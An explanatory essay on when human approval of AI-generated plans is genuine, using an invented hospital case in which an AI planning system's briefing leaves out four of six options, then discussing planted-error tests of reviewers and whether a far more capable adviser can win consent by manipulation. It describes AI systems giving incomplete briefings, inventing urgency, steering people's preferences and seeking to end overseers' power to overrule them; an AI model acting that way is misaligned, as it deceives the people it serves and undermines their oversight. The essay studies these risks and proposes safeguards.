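| Scope | The approver and whoever carries out the plan separately list what it permits, and the lists match | The approval covers "all necessary steps" | Synthesis, based on *Delegation Rights* |
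| Withdrawal | Staff rehearse stopping the plan and record what they could not undo | The approver can withdraw, but only after the irreversible step | Synthesis, based on *Delegation Rights* |

An approval that clearly fails any of the first four criteria is not genuine. Independent advice isn't always necessary, because people can make good decisions alone, but it becomes important when the stakes are high or the approver gets all her information from one source. Scope and withdrawal determine how much a valid approval covers and how long it lasts. Minor decisions, such as moving a meeting, don't need any of these tests.

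### A committee with 20 minutes

The following case is invented. A hospital runs dialysis units at Northgate, Central and Millbrook. Its AI planning system proposes closing Millbrook, which would save £900,000 a year. Millbrook's 60 patients would have to travel to Northgate or Central three times a week. A committee of seven has 20 minutes to approve the plan.

The AI system generated six options, but the briefing it wrote compares only closing Millbrook with closing Northgate. The system left out closing Central, shortening the hours at all three units, sharing a unit with a neighbouring hospital, and helping more patients to have dialysis at home. The committee has rejected 1 of the system's last 200 proposals.

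The case does not meet the disclosure criterion. Suppose shorter hours would save £700,000 a year, and the system dropped this option because its target was £800,000. A reasonable committee member would want to know that keeping Millbrook open with shorter hours would cost only £200,000 a year more than closing it. She might still vote to close it, but she would be making a different decision.

The facts don't show whether the members understand the plan. The chair could ask each of them what will happen to a patient who lives next to Millbrook, doesn't drive and starts dialysis at 7 a.m. A member who understands the plan should at least ask whether any transport runs that early. At least four members should pass this test, because four votes carry the decision. If only the kidney specialist understands the plan and the others copy her vote, she has made the decision alone.

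Capacity is also uncertain. The members could probably judge the plan in a day, but perhaps not in 20 minutes, which gives each of the seven less than three minutes to speak even if nobody spends time reading. Testing them on a practice plan with the same time limit would help settle the question.

Whether the vote is voluntary depends mostly on the deadline. If the members can postpone the vote without trouble, the 20 minutes put little pressure on them. If the system has labelled the plan urgent for no good reason, or the chair treats questions as obstruction, their agreement may not be voluntary.

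The committee has no independent advice, since the AI system wrote the briefing and would presumably answer any questions about it. The scope of "Close Millbrook" is also unclear. It could mean that the unit takes no new patients, or it could let an AI agent end the nurses' contracts and sell the machines.

Approval will be hard to withdraw once the nurses have left and the machines are gone, and the briefing doesn't say when this will happen. Stopping one agent may not be enough either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, other agents may carry on as if it still applied. One agent could stop moving patients while another kept cancelling the unit's supplies.

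The approval therefore fails on disclosure and lacks independent advice, and nobody has checked the other five criteria. The committee should not vote yet. Even an approval that met all seven criteria would not mean that the 60 patients had consented.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the committee had two days instead of 20 minutes, its members could read the briefing properly and ask about transport, so comprehension and capacity would probably improve. But the briefing would still describe only two options. More time would fix this disclosure problem only if somebody thought to ask what else the system had considered.

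Showing all six options in the original 20 minutes would fix disclosure but make comprehension worse, because the committee would have just over three minutes for each. Showing all six in a one-page table and discussing the best three would be better. The committee would then need to know who picked those three and why.

A review of the plan by a kidney specialist from another hospital might help more than any other single change. She would give independent advice and would probably ask why the briefing doesn't mention dialysis at home. But her signature would add little if she saw only the briefing and had ten minutes to read it.

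The approval would be just as defective if a human manager had written the same briefing and left out the same four options. The use of AI matters because the system can produce such briefings quickly and in large numbers, and because the members may have stopped questioning them.

The hospital could also change the plan itself by moving ten volunteers from Millbrook for three months and keeping the unit open so that they could go back. The committee could reasonably approve this with less information, since a mistake would be easier to correct. It would also learn how long the journeys really take.

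If the committee had rejected 40 of the last 200 proposals instead of 1, it would look more independent, but the briefing would still omit the same options and the members would have no more time. The rejections might only mean that the system often makes bad proposals. The EDPS advises organisations not to use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

### What one rejection in 200 means

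The committee's low rejection rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the committee approves almost anything. Suppose it never rejects a good proposal. Its rejection rate is then the share of proposals that are bad, multiplied by the share of bad ones that it catches. Many combinations give the same result:

| Bad proposals among the 200 | Share the committee catches | Rejected | Bad proposals approved |
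|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 39 |

The committee is perfect in the top row but barely affects the outcome in the bottom row, where the system's plan is in practice the decision, much as SCHUFA's score was. Other possible explanations are that members send weak drafts back before the formal vote, or that the system has learned not to propose things they dislike. If the one rejected proposal was good, the committee may not have caught any bad proposals.

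The hospital could check how the 199 approved proposals turned out. Requiring more rejections wouldn't solve the problem, because members could meet the target by rejecting good plans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies run a similar check on research work by recording each defect in AI-generated work and whether anyone found it during review or only afterwards. But this takes time, and people may never notice some of the harm. If a patient misses a session after a closure, perhaps nobody will connect it to the plan.

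### Planting 20 bad proposals

A faster method is to add 20 proposals known to be bad to the ordinary ones and count how many the committee rejects. The hospital then knows how many bad proposals the committee saw, which it could not know for the original 200. The range in the table shows how uncertain the result is with only 20 test proposals. The last column assumes that the committee's one real rejection was correct and that real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones.

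| Planted proposals rejected | 95% range for the true catch rate | Estimated bad proposals among the original 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1–32% | 10, of which 9 were approved |
| 10 of 20 | 27–73% | 2, of which 1 was approved |
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% | About 1, which was rejected |

With twenty proposals, the hospital can tell a careful committee from one that approves nearly everything, but not a good committee from a slightly better one. The last column is even less precise because it relies on a single real rejection. The hospital also has to count how many ordinary proposals the committee rejects during the test. Otherwise, a committee that rejected everything would get a perfect score, although its approval ratio would show that it couldn't tell good plans from bad.

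Independent experts should agree beforehand on why each planted proposal is bad. The proposals should look like the system's usual ones and arrive over several months. Committee members should know about the tests and agree to them, but not know which proposals are planted. Somebody outside the committee needs a list of the planted proposals so that the hospital never carries one out by mistake. Regulators already recommend similar exercises. The EDPS, for example, suggests regularly injecting anomalies where this won't harm anyone and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

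Some evidence suggests that experts can catch planted errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed 26 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then had 12 experts review the scores and rate how far they agreed with each. Given one altered score and one sound score at random, the experts' ratings would favour the sound one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But these experts had watched every video and scored it themselves before they saw the AI's scores. The dialysis committee would probably do worse unless its members also formed their own view first.

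There is little evidence on human reviewers in other settings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents at leading AI companies and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors pass on to them.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on a model that answers questions from a database. The checks stopped at least 70 percent of each kind of planted error, but the overall system stopped only 44 percent of the model's own wrong answers. If committees show a similar gap, one that rejects 18 of 20 planted proposals could still miss many real problems.

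Some of the 20 planted proposals should leave out an option that any kidney specialist would expect to see, because the main flaw in the dialysis briefing is also an omission. If all 20 contained wrong figures instead, the committee could reject every one and still not notice four missing options. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers, which together caught 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This result is also a reason not to rely on a second AI system as the committee's only independent adviser.

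The hospital should repeat the test, because the committee's habits can change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the adviser's own answers affect how quickly this happens. A committee that rejects 18 planted proposals in its first month with the system may reject far fewer after two years of good advice.

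## Consent to a far more capable adviser

The hospital committee could find the four missing options by asking a kidney specialist, because the specialist knows about as much as the planning system does. Suppose instead that an AI adviser understood dialysis better than any specialist and could predict how each committee member would react to every sentence in a briefing. It could then get the committee's approval for almost any plan, perhaps without anyone intending it.

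### The babysitter's problem

In 2024 the AI researcher Ramana Kumar asked how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have great power over. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. She may know that he will ask to paint if the paints are on the table, and to watch a film if he sees the remote control. He sincerely wants whatever he asks for, but the way she tidied the room determined what that would be.

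She may love the child and not mind what he does, but she still has to leave something on the table, and she knows what he will do as a result. If she tosses a coin, the coin decides instead of the child. Asking him first doesn't solve the problem, because his answer depends on when and how she asks. Kumar claims more generally that a party with enough power can manipulate any indicator of respect for someone's wishes, even by accident, so the problem remains when the stronger party has only good intentions.

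Some definitions of manipulation don't cover this case. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, count something as manipulation only if someone deliberately subverts honesty, transparency or autonomy, which the babysitter doesn't do. Christman (2022), in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation*, points out that discussions of respect for autonomy generally assume that the person showing respect doesn't directly affect the other person.

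Adults are harder to predict than small children, but asking them what they want affects their preferences too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it. An official may therefore like a plan partly because she approved it.

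Later satisfaction is an especially poor guide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose preferences can change in response to what an AI system does. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one he sees at −100 and each later one at +100, so his total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that uses only his original preferences won't, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will act to keep him one.

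No current AI system controls adults the way the babysitter controls the child. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the AI systems' effect on opinions wore off within a year. The problem concerns what would happen to consent if AI systems had much more control over adults.

### Byrnes's argument about free will

An obvious solution is to forbid the adviser to manipulate people. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody yet knows how to state this rule precisely enough. Steven Byrnes studies how to build safe AI with motivations loosely inspired by human ones, and takes no position on language models. His argument has five steps:

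1. People's goals are partly unsettled, and other people can change them. An instruction to help the official get what she wants doesn't say how the adviser may affect what she wants.
2. People distinguish counsel from manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will and see Ahmed as his instrument.
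3. This way of thinking treats a person's will as a starting point that nothing else caused. Learning about a cause weakens the impression. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases a hunger hormone may feel slightly like its puppet.
4. The better one party can predict another, the less the idea fits. A very capable adviser would see the official's deepest wishes as products of her biology, her circumstances and the briefings she reads.
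5. No formal definition has yet replaced the intuition.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that manipulation has no precise definition that would help engineers build safe AI. He worries most that an AI system with its own goal and a rule against manipulation could gradually shift people's standards while classifying every step as helpful advice. People do something similar. He points out that they write books about how to win friends and influence people, but would not advertise the same techniques as manipulation.

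The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the fifth step, reporting that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The second and fourth steps are more doubtful, and many of the replies under the essay challenge them.

One commenter defines deception, without mentioning free will, as A telling B falsehoods or half-truths that lead B to form false beliefs and act on them in a way that serves A. This definition covers the false Friday deadline, but not a complete and accurate briefing whose points the system arranged in the order that would produce a yes.

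Another commenter argues that a person's will need not be uncaused. It is her pursuit of what she judges by reason to be good, so counsel helps her see more accurately, while manipulation misleads her. This is a good answer to the fourth step. A man may be almost certain that his honest friend will refuse a bribe, but her refusal is still her own, so predicting how someone will respond to advice doesn't by itself make the advice manipulative. But a capable adviser might have several honest briefings to choose from, each giving the official good reasons for a different plan, and this account includes no rule for choosing among them.

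A third reply replaces the concept of manipulation with that of legitimacy. It borrows from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that people should normally defer to the opinions they expect to have later. Exceptions include opinions they will hold while drunk. Many people who know that trying heroin would make them want more still refuse it, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that learn from human feedback, and concludes that developers need to understand what caused a preference to change. Byrnes agrees that legitimacy is a helpful term, but says it stands for a complicated set of wishes and is not a definition. He is right, although judges have worked with an undefined idea of undue influence for two centuries.

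The most practical reply is for the user to instruct the system to do nothing she would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. If it admits that it likes pink ponies and plans to keep describing them attractively, she can tell it to stop. An objector answered that a user whom the system has already influenced might see nothing wrong, and that the system could also affect whether she ever asks. The commenter who proposed the instruction thought a system that truly wanted to obey would not look for such loopholes. They therefore disagree mostly about whether developers can train a system to want to obey, which no definition of manipulation would settle.

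### Three baselines and one bus route

Another approach is to compare what the official chooses with what she would choose under different conditions. Suppose she is about to keep route 14 because she believes its buses are full. In fact, most are nearly empty, though one early bus takes patients to dialysis. The table shows how three tests classify two things the system might do.

| Test | It corrects her mistake, and she closes the route | It invents a deadline, and she closes the route |
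|---|---|---|
| Would she have chosen this if the system had done nothing? | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Would she choose this after ideal reflection? | Counsel, if reflection favours closure | Counsel, if reflection favours closure |
| Does the adviser have no stake in her choice? | Counsel | Manipulation |

The first test wrongly treats a correction as manipulation. The AI researcher Max Harms has proposed a version of it as a stopgap, in which an AI system would be penalized for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He accepts that this is a bad solution, but replied to Byrnes that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people value for its own sake. For example, the system could tell Harms that a shop is closed, which would change his plans, but he doesn't want it to tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs, which might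 change how much he cares about them.

Harms's version would let the system correct the passenger numbers. But it might stop the system from showing the official a dialysis patient's account of the journey, if reading it would make her care more about access to hospital. She ought to hear from that patient, and people often find out what they value through such accounts. The test also becomes vague over time, because after five years of AI briefings nobody knows what she would think if she had never read one.

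The second test depends on what the official would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Her conclusion might vary with her starting point. If she began with the patients, she might care most about access, and if she began with the libraries that the savings could keep open, she might care most about cost. Someone would also have to work out her conclusion, and the obvious candidate is the system itself. It could then override her actual refusal by claiming that a wiser version of her would agree.

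The false deadline shows a further problem. The second test looks only at where she ends up, so a lie that moves her towards the right conclusion passes. Carroll and colleagues also show that choosing the right preferences doesn't guarantee that a person will keep them. Their character Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one, so a system that served his ambition would destroy it.

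The third test gives the right answer in both cases. Byrnes likes much about it but objects that a good teacher is not indifferent. A teacher notices when a student is confused and tries another explanation. That means caring what the student ends up believing, and beliefs affect desires. One commenter suggests that an adviser could care whether the official understands the evidence without caring what she concludes.

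This seems the most promising of the three ideas, but it leaves a gap. Suppose two briefings present the same facts in different orders. The system predicts that the official will close route 14 if the passenger counts come first and keep it if the patient's account comes first. She would understand the evidence equally well either way, so an adviser that aims only for understanding has no reason to prefer one order, even though the order determines her decision. The system could at least show her both briefings and tell her what it predicted. She would learn that she has no settled view, and could ask for more time or consult the riders.

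Another commenter suggests checking for manipulation by looking at an adviser's effect on many people instead of one. If the adviser ends up convincing everyone to choose pink ponies, including people who hate horses, it is probably manipulating them. With counsel, the result should depend on the person being advised. A city could test this by having the system advise practice officials with different priorities and checking whether they all close route 14. The test has limits, which the commenter partly acknowledges. Good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer, and a system could let people's values decide between two plans while steering them away from a third.

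Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for an AI system that can change people's preferences, including versions of the first two tests. Each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious target, the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

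### A helper that needs permission

Definitions of manipulation might matter less if an AI system did nothing without permission. In *Consent*, JenniferRM lists just three posts about consent on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One is Kumar's, and another is a 2019 post by the researcher Abram Demski, who suggests basing cooperation on consent instead of good outcomes.

Demski imagines a confused golem that hates every moment of its existence but sincerely believes it loves life. A helper that tried to satisfy the golem's deepest preferences might kill it, while one that respected its autonomy could discuss what it wants but wouldn't kill it or try to talk it into wanting to die.

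He then describes a household robot that acts only when its owner wants something done and understands the consequences. It sits still until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet, and it won't pry into her private life, even if doing so would make it more useful. A robot that needed explicit permission for every movement would be useless, so it may infer consent from context. For example, if it knows she takes cream in her coffee, it can add the cream without asking.

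A commenter objected that an AI system that had correctly learned human values would respect autonomy anyway, because people value it. Demski replied that the requirement is useful in case the system has learned those values wrongly. This is a real advantage, because a robot that misjudges what is good for its owner still has to explain its plan to her, and she can say no.

The proposal has several difficulties, most of which Demski raises himself:

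- **Consequences.** A trip to buy bananas slightly alters the weather and may change which cities hurricanes hit years later. The owner needn't consent to that. But if the robot chose its steps so that the storms would cause an economic collapse, it would need separate permission. Nobody has a precise rule for telling these cases apart.
- **Beliefs and wishes.** The robot has to work out what its owner understands and wants, although people are inconsistent about both. Systems that aim at good outcomes face the same problem.
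- **Other people.** A baby cannot consent to a nappy change, and an action that affects everyone would seem to need everyone's consent.

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems that follow moral duties instead of pursuing the best outcome might pose distinctive safety risks.

Kumar's problem also applies here, because the robot has to explain its plans before the owner can consent to them. If it can predict her response to every explanation, its choice of explanation may determine her answer. Demski's design gives the robot less reason to exploit this, since the robot isn't supposed to favor any particular outcome. But the robot is still in the babysitter's position and has to choose some explanation.

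### What medicine does about unequal power

Medicine has managed without a precise definition of manipulation, even though doctors have always known more than their patients. It relies partly on the stronger party's duties, such as a researcher's duty to check a volunteer's consent. The stronger party could also bear the burden of proof, as it does in undue influence cases about large gifts. The developer of a very capable adviser would then have to show that approvals vary with the approver's priorities, and officials would not have to prove that the adviser steered them.

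Medicine also uses independent review. An ethics board judges a trial before researchers approach any patients, and a trial it rejects cannot go ahead, however many people would volunteer. After consenting, patients can still leave a trial or complain about a doctor, and an official needs similar ways to reopen a decision. Kumar argues that respecting someone's wishes is an ongoing task, because people need room to change their minds and to notice things they could not have foreseen.

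Medicine limits what people can consent to. Some limits prevent serious harm. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers themselves are among the subjects. Other limits apply to relationships in which consent is unreliable. Professional codes forbid doctors to have sexual relationships with their current patients, even willing ones, because no one, including the patient, can be sure how much the doctor's position influenced the patient's consent. A third kind of limit protects people's freedom to make later choices, such as leaving a trial.

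The second and third kinds suit a far more capable adviser best. A city could forbid its AI system to seek approval for anything that would end the official's power to overrule the system, hide its records from outside reviewers or remove its contract's expiry date. If the system produced a brilliant argument for one of these steps, the official could refuse without finding the flaw in it, because the rule doesn't allow her to agree.

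Such limits sometimes block genuine consent. A dying patient, for example, might have excellent reasons to volunteer for a fatal experiment. This objection to the limits is weaker in the case of the official, who exercises power on behalf of riders and has no personal right to give it away.

Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AI systems one day have desires and matter morally, humans would impair their autonomy by shaping those desires so that the systems serve willingly. By the same reasoning, an official's willingness to give up control does little to justify her doing so if an adviser shaped her desires to make her willing.

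### Can these protections hold?

The first argument for relying on such protections is that, like the Etridge protocol for banks, they don't require anyone to detect manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for the related reason that people generally manage to help friends whose preferences change, in ways both sides find acceptable, even though philosophers have no agreed theory of how to do it. One person who replied to Byrnes likewise accepts that there is no exact line between help and manipulation, but thinks people can judge the difference well enough to produce a future they like.

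Protections can also combine. An adviser that persuaded the official would still have to persuade the outside planner, the council and the riders, and a fixed expiry date would limit the damage if the adviser persuaded them all.

The case against is that the adviser can influence every one of these people too. An ethics board protects patients because its members can follow the researchers' reasoning. If the planner understands the adviser no better than the official does, a second signature adds little. Recourse depends on someone feeling wronged, but as Byrnes remarks, a brainwashed person would be very happy in hindsight to have been brainwashed. Even firm limits depend on people who can repeal them, and a council that has read ten years of excellent briefings may see the ban on automatic contract renewal as an outdated nuisance.

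Some protections are stronger than others, though the critics are right that none is stronger than the people who maintain it. An adviser that writes everything the planner reads can influence her far more easily than one that has never dealt with her. Some checks also depend less on judgment. If the city tries out a closure and the clinic counts missed dialysis appointments, a persuasive briefing won't change the count, but it may affect how people interpret it. The city could also require two council votes a year apart before anyone relaxes a limit, and hear evidence at the second vote from people who don't use the system.

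That last safeguard becomes harder to provide as more people rely on the same adviser. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power, although he doubts that anyone could eliminate it. For a city, this could mean paying some planners to keep working without the system, even in years when its advice is better than theirs.
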